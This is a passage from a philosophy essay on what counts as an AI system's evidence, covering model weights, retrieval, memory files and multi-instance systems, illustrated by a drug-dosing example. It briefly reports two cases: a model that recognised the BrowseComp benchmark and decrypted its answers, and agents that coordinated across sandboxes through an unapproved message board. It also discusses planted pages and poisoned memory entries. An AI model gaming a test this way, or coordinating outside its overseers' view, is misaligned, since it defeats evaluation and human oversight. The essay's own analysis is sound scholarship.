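It is also hard to be sure that only a probe can detect something. Before Villuri and colleagues added worked examples, their small model's answers showed no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. If a short prompt would bring out the warning, the model can at least recall it with help. The ability view requires unaided reflection, so on that view the warning would still not be the model's evidence until someone supplied the prompt.

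### The case for tacit knowledge

The strongest reason to credit a model with knowing facts it cannot state comes from work on tacit knowledge. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account, which places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program explicitly knows that Paris is the capital of France if it stores that statement and looks it up. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, so a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

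Davies denied that neural networks meet this standard. Budding argues that the architecture of current language models allows them to meet it, and that some probably do. The Eiffel Tower experiment provides the kind of evidence needed, because changing one stored association also changed the model's answers to related questions. Budding describes the evidence as convincing but preliminary, and acknowledges a dispute over whether such states count as knowledge. A system might follow a rule without having the concepts needed to state it.

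In the dosing case, editing can also show more than a probe can. Researchers could remove the stored connection between X and the blood thinner and see whether the system's recommendation changed. If it did, the connection was already influencing the choice, which is some reason to count it as the system's own. If the recommendation stayed the same, the connection was not influencing it.

Something can influence a model's answers without being evidence. For example, a model can learn from stereotyped text to associate doctors with men, and that association may affect its answers without giving it any reason to believe that a particular doctor is a man. To have the warning as evidence, the system must be able to weigh it against its other evidence, and tacit knowledge does not guarantee that it can.

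### Doubts about knowledge and credence in models

Applying E=K to a model presupposes that models can know things, which many philosophers doubt. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current language models do not know anything and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists.

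Part of the disagreement is about what knowledge requires. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama 3, it generated the claims that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. It therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a model's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because it could explain the classification correctly step by step. The first definition seems too strict, since many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs.

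The survey is weak evidence about Williamson's own view. Fierro and colleagues translate his view as the claim that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and 84% of the philosophers rejected the definition based on that claim. But Williamson's refusal to analyse knowledge does not commit him to such a store.

Keeling and Street also question whether models have credences. They find it plausible but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's hidden states whether statements are true, which suggests that the states carry information about truth. This does not show that the states are beliefs or that they come in degrees. In principle, a probe could succeed just as well if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

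Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, but it generates the reply by random sampling and might have given a different number. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probabilities of tokens such as "true" and "false". Both results depend on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. If *x*ₖ is the score the network gives to token *k*, and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is

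*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*).

Suppose the system can answer only "yes" or "no" to whether X interacts, and "yes" has a probability of 2% at temperature 1. That probability becomes 12.5% at temperature 2 and about 0.04% at temperature 0.5. If these numbers were the system's credences, a user could push its credence past the 3.6% threshold by raising the temperature, without giving it any evidence.

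Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is not an arbitrary choice, because it is typically the value used in training. But they see no positive account of why the spread of answers at that temperature should reveal a credence. Token probabilities are also difficult to treat as credences, because they attach to pieces of text, whereas a credence is an attitude to a claim.

Economists often infer credences from choices instead. On that approach, a system that consistently chose Y at the stakes in the dosing case would count as having a credence above 3.6% in an interaction, if its other choices fitted the same pattern. Keeling and Street set this interpretation aside because the researchers they discuss claim to be measuring something that explains a model's behaviour, not a convenient summary of it.

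If models have no credences, there is nothing they ought to do relative to their degrees of belief. On accounts where evidence requires belief, they would also have no evidence. But evidential probability does not depend on anyone's credence, so there could still be something the dosing system ought to do relative to its evidence, provided that possessing evidence is a matter of being able to recall and use it.

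## Information reachable through search, retrieval and tools

If researchers published the warning about drug X after a model's training ended, no prompt or probe could find it in the weights. The dosing system could then learn of the interaction only through a tool, a program that the model can call while it works. A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search tool, reads the results and can search again before it answers. In tests for *CORE* (2026), one agent correctly answered 4.58% of a set of difficult questions without tools, 62.61% with a basic search tool and 70.84% with a more precise one. These figures measure what the agent could reach, but not what evidence it had before it searched.

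### From a page to a decision

Suppose a warning is on one page of a drug database. Before it can affect the system's recommendation, the system must form a suitable query, the search tool must return the page, the relevant text must enter the model's context, and the model must use it.

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) distinguish between a system's sources, such as pages, files and tool results, the claims that can be derived from them, and the messages selected for a single call to a model. The database page remains a source throughout, but its content is available in a given call only if a message in that call's context contains it. The warning can therefore be available to the system in one call and missing from the next.

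An agent often never makes a suitable query. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) examined failed attempts at BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and traced about 78% of the failures to the stage before the agent had a reliable search direction. A wrong guess can also misdirect later queries. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that, in the cases where GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 tended to drop a failed guess and return to the original clues, whereas Claude kept searching for the guessed answer.

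A reasonable query may still miss relevant information. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that inspired later research, and about half of the relevant papers never appeared in an agent's search results. Searching more doesn't reliably help. On *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark set in Korean contexts, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by 1% and raised another's by 4%.

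The agent then has to choose among the results. In the *ScholarCatalyst* tests, one agent kept only 57%, and another only 48%, of the relevant papers that the search tool had ranked in its top 100. The software around a model may also shorten older messages to save space. Alglave and Cousot treat a summary as a new message, which needs its own check, if it changes what the original asserts. If a summary turns "do not give X with blood thinners" into "X has some known interactions", the context no longer supports the original warning.

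A model may draw the wrong conclusion even when the right text is in its context. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) calls this a synthesis failure and finds that its frequency depends on the material. Synthesis failures accounted for 48.2–60.1% of questions on collections built from Wikipedia, while failures to retrieve the evidence accounted for 42.7–46.5% of questions on another collection.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the system has as evidence |
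|---|---|---|
| Before the query | Nothing prompts a search for the interaction | That the database exists, and how reliable it is |
| After the search | The page is missing from the results | That this query did not find a warning |
| After selection | The system does not open the page, or a summary drops the warning | Whatever the selected titles, extracts and summaries support |
| With the warning in the context | The model overlooks or misreads it | Disputed |

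A message in the context can also fail to support the claim the system needs. In Alglave and Cousot's example, an agent helping Oma renew her passport checks her draft and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record stays in the context and is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one. In their framework, a message's presence in the context establishes only that it is available, not that the sources support its claim. Similarly, if a doctor adds a medicine after the dosing system has searched for interactions, "no interactions found" is evidence only about the earlier list.

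### How often search agents find the answer

The best agents now find the answers to most BrowseComp questions. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, although another table it cites lists the model at 90.4%. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page lists scores from earlier in 2026 of 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.4% for GPT-5.5. The developers reported most of these scores themselves.

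BrowseComp scores may overstate how well agents search, because answers to the benchmark have leaked onto the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted the answers. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) measured accuracies ranging from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b, which made a median of 33 searches per question, to 74.1% for GLM 5.1, which made a median of 14.

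An average score is also weak evidence that an agent will find a particular fact. An agent that scores 90% might find the same nine facts in ten on every attempt and never find the tenth, or it might find each fact on nine attempts in ten. If the warning about X is one that it never finds, the average is no reason to count it as available.

### Otto's notebook

Some written information would count as the agent's own before the agent reads it, if an argument in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) is right. The paper compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address there and goes to 53rd Street.

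Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because he uses the notebook as she uses her memory. On their view, if a Twin Otto were identical except that his notebook mistakenly listed 51st Street, he would believe that the museum was there. Two people can therefore have different beliefs even if their bodies are the same inside.

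Three features of the case are central:

- The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- Its information is "directly available without difficulty".
- He automatically endorses what he finds in it.

Otto also consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this. They do not require perfect access. Otto cannot read the notebook in the shower, just as Inga cannot use her memory while asleep.

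If they are right, the wide view and the ability view could treat notebook entries as stored information. This would not make every entry good evidence, since Twin Otto's belief is false and someone could fill a notebook with groundless guesses.

### A memory file, a company database and the open web

Some AI systems keep a private memory file of notes for later use. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies Otto's conditions to such stores. Whether a store is constantly and directly available depends on how quickly the system can read it compared with a step of reasoning, and whether the system consults and trusts it depends on how developers set it up. *The Library Theorem* (2026) adds that a model which "already knows" the answer and ignores the store is not functioning as part of a larger system. A large store doesn't help if retrieval is poor. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes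 that the stored history then makes the model's task no easier.

| Condition | Private memory file | Company database | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant presence and use | Yes, if the software loads it before each decision | Only if each decision includes a lookup | Rarely |
| Easy access | Yes, while it is short or well indexed | Yes for a drug's name, less so for an unusual question | Often not |
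| Automatic trust | Usually | Depends on the system's instructions | Unwise |
| Past endorsement | Yes, if only the system writes to it | No, since other people wrote the entries | No |

A short memory file that the software always loads comes closest to Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their criteria for most people, though they allowed that certain files on a computer might qualify. A company database falls between the memory file and the Internet, and Clark and Chalmers accept that such cases may have no definite answer.

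Automatic trust is the least suitable of these conditions for an account of evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people ought to check what a language model tells them, so a person who uses one well does not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. A system that reads web pages carefully does not meet them either. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always correct. His memories still seem to be his own. A dosing system that checks its notes for errors surely has at least as much evidence as one that accepts them all. An account of evidence would therefore do better to require good reason to trust the record.

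### Whether unread notes belong to the agent

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler objects that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only by giving him an occurrent belief, one currently before his mind. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. Once we know what he is thinking, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of where he goes.

But Inga's memory also guides her by bringing something to mind. Gertler accepts this and concludes that neither the notebook nor Inga's stored beliefs are, strictly speaking, part of the mind. Applying her position to evidence leads back to Feldman's narrow view, on which a sleeping person has no evidence for what she knows. Anyone who rejects that result needs another reason to count Inga's memory as evidence but not the notebook.

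The obvious objection to counting Otto's notebook as evidence he already has is that he must look at the page, as Goldman's train passenger must open his eyes to learn about the landscape. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since they think information passes from the notebook to Otto's brain within a single system. Otto also differs from the passenger, who has never seen the landscape, in that he once learned the address and deliberately kept it. This favours requiring past endorsement in an account of evidence, despite Clark and Chalmers's doubts about that condition. A note that the dosing system wrote after reading a warning then has a much better claim to be its evidence than a web page it has never opened.

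This matters much less for action. Kiesewetter's general constraint already covers a memory file the system has time to open, and a file it has no time to open is as useless to it as Jill's unread journal.

### A query that nothing suggests

Information that is one query away can still be hard to reach if the system doesn't know which query to make. Suppose X interacts dangerously with a herbal tea that the patient drinks. The database contains a warning, but nothing in the system's context mentions tea. As before, the system's evidence makes a harmful interaction 2% probable. If there is one, it is equally likely to involve any of 50 substances, and the system has to search for each one separately.

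A given query then has a 0.02/50 = 0.0004 chance of finding a warning. Finding one would let the system recommend Y, worth 6, instead of a harmful dose of X, worth −100, which is a gain of 106. The expected gain from the query is

0.0004 × 106 ≈ 0.042.

If the delay from each query reduces utility by 0.05, no query is worth making, even the one that would succeed. The system should recommend X.

Now suppose the doctor's notes mention that the patient drinks the tea, so that the tea accounts for half of the 2%. The expected gain from searching for it is 0.01 × 106 = 1.06, about 21 times the cost, so the system should make the query. The warning was one query away in both cases, but the notes changed the system's evidence about which query to make.

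A pharmacist might object that a competent adviser always asks about herbal products. If the system was instructed or trained to ask, it does have a cue to make the query. If the developer left out a standard checklist, the fault lies in how the developer equipped the system, just as the fault in *The T. J. Hooper* lay in sending out tugs without radios.

Speed can also change whether searching is worthwhile. A system that could run all 50 searches at once would gain 0.02 × 106 = 2.12 and lose a total of 0.05 in running them, so it should run them even though it doesn't know which one will matter. A doctor who has to type each query may be right not to start.

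### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A page in the context may conflict with facts in the model's weights. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each preceded by a confident false statement, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

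The models followed the false statement less often when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. Claude did so 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. False statements also displaced well-known facts less often. GPT-5.5 gave up its own answer in 71.0% of cases for subjects with the most Wikipedia visits, compared with 94.6% for those with the fewest.

Instructions made the largest difference. In a test with 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false statement every time when told to use only the document. When told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

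A model with no good answer of its own may reasonably accept a document's answer, and without any document the models answered only 39.6–62.0% of the questions correctly. But GPT-5.5 also accepted 98.7% of the false statements about the best-known subjects when it had not answered first. The effect of the instructions suggests that the models could often still retrieve their stored answers, so on the ability view many of those answers would count as evidence that the models had but failed to weigh.

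When retrieval adds evidence to a model's context, it can also make the model less likely to recall facts it has learned. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded learned answers in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question.

### False and planted pages

Someone who wants to sell X might publish a page falsely claiming that X is safe with the patient's medicines. On E=K, the system's evidence can include the fact that the page makes this claim, but not the claim itself, because it is false. Schroeder could count the claim as subjective evidence. On either view, how much the page should change the system's confidence that X is safe depends on how likely such a page would be if X were dangerous.

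Suppose an interaction is initially 10% probable, so that X is worth −1 and Y is the better choice. The system then finds a page reporting that X is safe. An honest website would publish that report for 90% of safe combinations and 10% of dangerous ones. If the system can be sure that the site is honest, the probability of an interaction falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012.

X is then worth about 8.7, and the system ought to recommend it.

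Suppose instead that, before reading the page, the system's evidence gives a 30% chance that the site would publish the report whatever the facts were. The report then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37 if X is dangerous and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 if X is safe. The probability of an interaction after reading it is

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.93) ≈ 0.042.

X is now worth about 5.3, and the system should recommend Y. What it should recommend depends on its evidence about the site, and would be the same if the report were true.

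If what a system ought to do depends on its evidence, a liar can change what it ought to do. If the system has every reason to trust a forged page that recommends a harmful drug, it ought to recommend that drug. This is uncomfortable, but anyone who accepts an evidence-relative ought already accepts the same result for a doctor who receives a forged laboratory report. It does not excuse a system that believes whatever it retrieves, because it is common knowledge that some pages are planted.

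A planted entry in a memory file is harder to guard against, because it looks like something the system once had reason to write. Gertler imagines that someone secretly replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that lists 51st Street. She argues that an hour is too short for the copy's contents to become his standing beliefs. But Otto cannot tell the difference and will walk to the wrong street. If other people can write to the dosing system's memory file, an entry reporting that X is safe is only as reliable as those people.

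### Text in the context that the model does not use

Several studies suggest that models fail to use information they have already retrieved. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, every agent's average share of key documents found was 4.6 to 14.0 percentage points higher than its accuracy. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) found that one agent, Miro-30B, searched persistently but had trouble picking relevant information out of dense text.

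The gap of 4.6 to 14.0 points does not measure how often agents neglect evidence, because an agent may find only one of several documents it needs and fail for lack of the others. It may also succeed without finding them all. In the *CORE* tests, accuracy was higher than the share of relevant documents retrieved.

Tests that supply the evidence directly avoid this difficulty. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models texts that contained evidence for the right answer. The share of questions that the models consistently answered correctly rose on all four datasets, but some models guessed more often on some datasets, probably because the texts were long. These models were small or older. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 92.0% on a long-context benchmark, according to LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*. Some of the remaining 8% may be reasoning errors, so even this score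 does not measure how often the model overlooked the text.

Suppose the warning about X is on page 212 of a 300-page file in the dosing system's context, and the system recommends X without mentioning the warning. If the system possesses evidence simply by having it in context, it has conclusive evidence of the interaction and ought to recommend Y. If the model must actually use the text to possess it as evidence, the system's evidence may include only that it processed the file and detected no warning, which would favour X.

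Neither answer fits every case. If the model has time to check the file for each of the patient's medicines, and would find the warning by doing so, the warning should still count as part of its evidence when it neglects to check. The model is then like the enthusiastic doctor who has studied a drug's side effects but doesn't think of them. But if the model would miss the warning even when asked directly whether page 212 mentions an interaction, the text is as useless to it as Sara's memory of the rain is to her, although every word is in the context.

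In intermediate cases, a model may find the warning only when someone else asks exactly the right question. This should rarely matter for a dosing system, because it can take its questions from the patient's list of medicines. A system that reads the same file to answer a general request about the patient's care has no such list to work through, so the case for counting the warning as part of its evidence is weaker.

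## Evidence spread across many AI instances and the organization that runs them

A warning can also be split between two running copies of the dosing system. Suppose instance A is processing the patient's file, which shows that the patient takes a medicine, M. Instance B has just read a new safety bulletin about an interaction between X and M. Neither instance has seen both documents, so neither can tell that X is dangerous for this patient.

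Each instance ought to recommend X on its own evidence. A's evidence makes an interaction 2% probable, as before, so X is worth 7.8. Suppose B knows that one patient in a hundred takes M, and that the bulletin rules out any other interaction. If someone asked B about a patient it knew nothing else about, the probability of an interaction would be 1% and X would be worth 8.9. But the file and the bulletin together make the interaction certain, so X is worth −100, compared with 6 for Y. If the agent is the whole system rather than a single instance, what it ought to do depends on whether its evidence includes what A and B know between them.

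### Distributed knowledge and common knowledge

Computer scientists faced a similar question when they designed networks of processors with separate memories. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines several senses in which a group can know something. Each state of group knowledge in the table implies the ones above it.

| State | Definition | "The patient takes M" | "X is dangerous for this patient" |
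|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it | Yes | Yes |
| Someone knows | At least one member knows it | Yes | No |
| Everyone knows | Every member knows it | No | No |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end | No | No |

If B sends the bulletin to A, A can work out that X is dangerous, and the danger is no longer merely distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses call this kind of change fact discovery.

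Common knowledge is harder to achieve, as a well-known puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because for all she can tell, her own forehead is clean and Bob sees no mud. Their father then announces to them both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have answered yes, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way. The father told them only what each already knew, but he made it common knowledge. Telling each child privately would not have helped them.

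Instances may need common knowledge when they have to act together. Suppose the patient would benefit if A stopped M at the same time as B started X, but either change alone would be harmful. A proposes the plan in a message that might get lost, so it needs a confirmation from B. B's confirmation might get lost too, so B needs to know that it arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses show that messages can't create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. They also describe weaker states that practical systems can reach, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a notion of common knowledge for settings where the traditional kind does not arise. An agent that maximizes expected value doesn't need common knowledge, since it can go ahead once the risk of acting alone is small enough. Recommending Y to the patient requires no coordination, because only one instance needs to know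 both facts.

### What copies of a model share

Halpern and Moses assume that what a processor knows depends on its local history, which consists of its starting information and the events it has since observed. For an instance of a language model, the weights supply the starting information and the context supplies the rest. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own context. Every instance can therefore use a fact that the model reliably recalls, but only B can use the bulletin, because only B has read it. Instances can also recall different things from the same weights, since recall depends on the context. For example, the bulletin might prompt B to recall something about M that A does not.

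If processors based all their knowledge on a single shared memory, anything one of them knew would be common knowledge. AI instances that share a database come close to this only for entries that all of them retrieve.

Because copies have the same weights, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the probability that at least three are right is

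0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

But if all five judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

The difference can change what the dosing system should recommend. Suppose its evidence gives a 10% probability of an interaction, and five copies then examine the patient's file and all report that X is safe. Each copy has a 70% chance of being right, whether X is safe or not. The middle row of the table assumes that the copies all give the same answer half the time and judge independently the other half.

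| How the copies judge | Chance that the majority is right | Probability of an interaction after five reports of safety | Expected value of X | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 0.2% | 9.8 | X |
| Together half the time | 77% | 3.7% | 5.9 | Y |
| Always together | 70% | 4.5% | 5.0 | Y |

Even in the middle row, five favourable reports out of five are not quite enough to justify recommending X. How often real copies make the same mistakes varies with the task. A developer can estimate this by giving several copies questions with known answers.

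Copies that have read different documents can add more evidence, because the documents are separate. But if five copies report the same database entry, the system still has only one entry to rely on.

### Three accounts of a group's evidence

On the simplest account, a group's evidence is the sum of its members' evidence. The dosing system's evidence then includes both the patient's file and the bulletin, so it ought to recommend Y even if no message passes between A and B. This has the same fault as counting Jill's unopened journal as part of her evidence, since nothing in the system would lead it to choose Y. The fault grows with the number of instances, because if a million copies are running, almost any fact has probably just been read by at least one of them.

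A stricter account includes only what the members have shared. According to *When Do Groups Know* in The Philosophers' Magazine, the most widely held view of this kind is that a group has something as a reason if its members jointly accept it as the group's reason, or would do so. Members can accept a claim without believing it, but accepting it commits them to acting as if it were true. Conversely, jurors might all believe a rumour about the defendant without accepting it as a reason for their verdict.

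But a group that can choose what to accept can also get rid of unwelcome evidence. If A and B exchanged messages and agreed to disregard the bulletin, the danger would no longer be part of the system's evidence. This is hardly better than letting Jill's wishful thinking change what she ought to do. Frederick Schmitt's version requires a reason that all members would be willing to accept. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis objects that under this requirement a company could avoid knowing anything technical by hiring one untrained summer intern.

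Jennifer Lackey's account of justified group belief combines parts of both ideas. It requires a significant percentage of the group's operative members, roughly those whose views help determine what the group does, to hold the belief with justification. Their grounds must also fit together, and the belief would have to remain probable if the members shared all their relevant evidence and reasoned about it properly.

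Suppose most instances of the dosing system justifiably believe that X is safe for this patient. If A and B disclosed what they know, that belief would no longer be justified, so on Lackey's account the system is not justified in holding it. But the system is not justified in believing that X is dangerous either, because no instance believes this. Distributed evidence can therefore defeat a group's belief without justifying the opposite one.

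Goldberg's ceiling principle is similarly asymmetric, since missing evidence can lower a person's justification but never raise it. Benton's objection from probability also applies here, because the system's present evidence already reflects the chance that another instance has unfavourable information. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible*, raises several objections to Lackey's account and proposes an alternative.

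For decisions, a better account is that a group's evidence is whatever its procedures would bring together in time. If the dosing software forwards every new bulletin to the instances whose patients take the medicine, the danger can count as part of the system's evidence shortly before the message reaches A. The danger doesn't count if B just closes the bulletin. This account applies the ability view to a group, with the same time limit the view needs for a single agent.

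| Situation | Sum of members' evidence | What members have shared | What procedures can bring together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would forward the bulletin | Y | X | X |
| The software will forward it in time, but has not yet done so | Y | X | Y |
| A has received and accepted it | Y | Y | Y |

A can also ask whether other instances know of a danger. Suppose one question to all of them would bring out warnings about a quarter of the interactions that exist. Discovering an interaction is worth 106, as before, so the expected gain from asking is

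0.02 × 0.25 × 106 = 0.53,

so A ought to ask if the delay would cost less than that.

On this account, a badly organized group has less evidence, which is awkward. But so does a person who has neglected to search, and the same reply applies. The poor organization may mean that the developer failed earlier, perhaps by disappointing what Goldberg calls legitimate expectations, but it doesn't give A any better grounds for choosing Y now.

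### Why groups fail to pool what they know

A and B are in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where each member's facts favour one option and only the combined facts show that another is better. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this experimental design in 1985. According to *Consilience* (2026), people in such experiments are more likely to mention and repeat facts that several members already know than facts known to only one.

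In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) ran the experiment with both people and language models. In one task, four members have to choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each member also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is already just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking the tunnel. A group that pools these four facts can see that it should take the driveway to North Hill.

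On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. Instances of GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts. So the model did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when its instances had to pool them through discussion.

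The researchers then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups of instances answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single instances with all the facts scored 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, 67.1%, which was 31 points below its score with all the facts. Some of the difficulty is deliberate, as the researchers kept 57 of the tasks because GPT-4.1 rarely solved them before discussion but usually solved them with all the facts. They did not choose these tasks based on results after discussion.

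Li and colleagues ran a further test on 18 tasks to find out whether the instances failed to share facts or failed to use them.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each instance's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Each instance must state one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |

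The instances could use the facts once they had them. Asking them to share was much less effective than making them share. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 instances that they had different information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though there were only a few tasks for each group size.

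All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may pool facts better. *Consilience*, from August 2026, still describes existing methods as only partial solutions.

The results count against the sum account, which assigns the group the same evidence in every condition because the group always starts with the same facts. A group of GPT-4.1 instances almost never acts on those facts after an ordinary discussion, but nearly always does when full disclosure is automatic. An account based on procedures captures this difference.

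The relevant procedures may include some that nobody designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through a message board the company had not approved. About 1,200 agents used it from separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), according to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of the investigation. A developer who assumed that these agents had separate evidence because they had separate contexts would have been wrong.

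### Evidence that instances may not share

Sometimes pooling evidence is technically easy but forbidden. Suppose A works for a hospital, and B learned of the interaction from unpublished trial data that a drug company supplied in confidence. The software could copy B's context into A's, but B has a duty not to disclose the data.

Under Kiesewetter's general constraint, the evidence that matters for a later choice is the evidence the agent would have if it did what it ought to do until then. If the duty of confidentiality is decisive, the system ought to keep the two contexts separate. The trial data are then not part of the evidence for A's choice, and A ought to recommend X.

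A drug company's interest in secrecy hardly seems to outweigh a patient's life, so B might have a duty to warn A if it knew that the patient existed. But B could learn this only from A, which has its own duty to keep the patient's file confidential. Each instance lacks the fact that would justify an exception, and only the other instance has it.

The developer could solve this by allowing B to answer one narrow question, such as whether there is a serious reason not to combine X with M. A yes would give A strong evidence without revealing any data. But the developer would have to plan for refusals, because if B refused only when a combination was dangerous, each refusal would reveal the danger.

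When a single instance has both facts in its context, however, it has conclusive evidence that X is dangerous for the patient, and a promise of secrecy doesn't remove that evidence. The instance should not recommend X, even if it isn't allowed to explain why.

### What a company knows

Courts face the problem of distributed knowledge when they decide what a company knew. American law usually treats a company as knowing whatever any of its employees learns at work. As *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out, managers could divide up the work so that no employee ever knows enough to make the company liable. The collective knowledge doctrine closes this gap by adding together what different employees know.

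The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough gave a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single payment. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

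The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit approved the instruction and upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge into small components, and that they can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had put them together.

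According to the court, two head tellers in the case knew both how McDonough withdrew his money and that the bank had to file reports, so the evidence did not depend on combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that one of them had deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". But the jury acquitted both head tellers of aiding the offence, so it may not have relied on what they knew. The decision endorses collective knowledge in principle but is not a clear example of it, although *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* presents it as a case in which no employee knew enough. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that courts have invoked the doctrine only sporadically.

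Diamantis argues that the doctrine confuses information with knowledge. In his simplified version of the case, one teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a teller at another branch knows that a customer withdrew $5,500 there, and a third employee knows the reporting rule. The two customers are the same person. Pooling the employees' knowledge gives the bank three facts, but not the conclusion that it must file a report. Someone would still have to match the customers, add the amounts and apply the rule. Diamantis thinks courts attribute these inferences to the company without noticing, and that without some limit, the company would count as knowing everything that follows from what its employees know.

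His distinction also applies to the first of Halpern and Moses's definitions. The imaginary person who knows everything the members know is also assumed to draw the conclusions that follow. In the dosing case, this requires only one short inference from the file and the bulletin, but in other cases the inference might be too hard for any member of the group.

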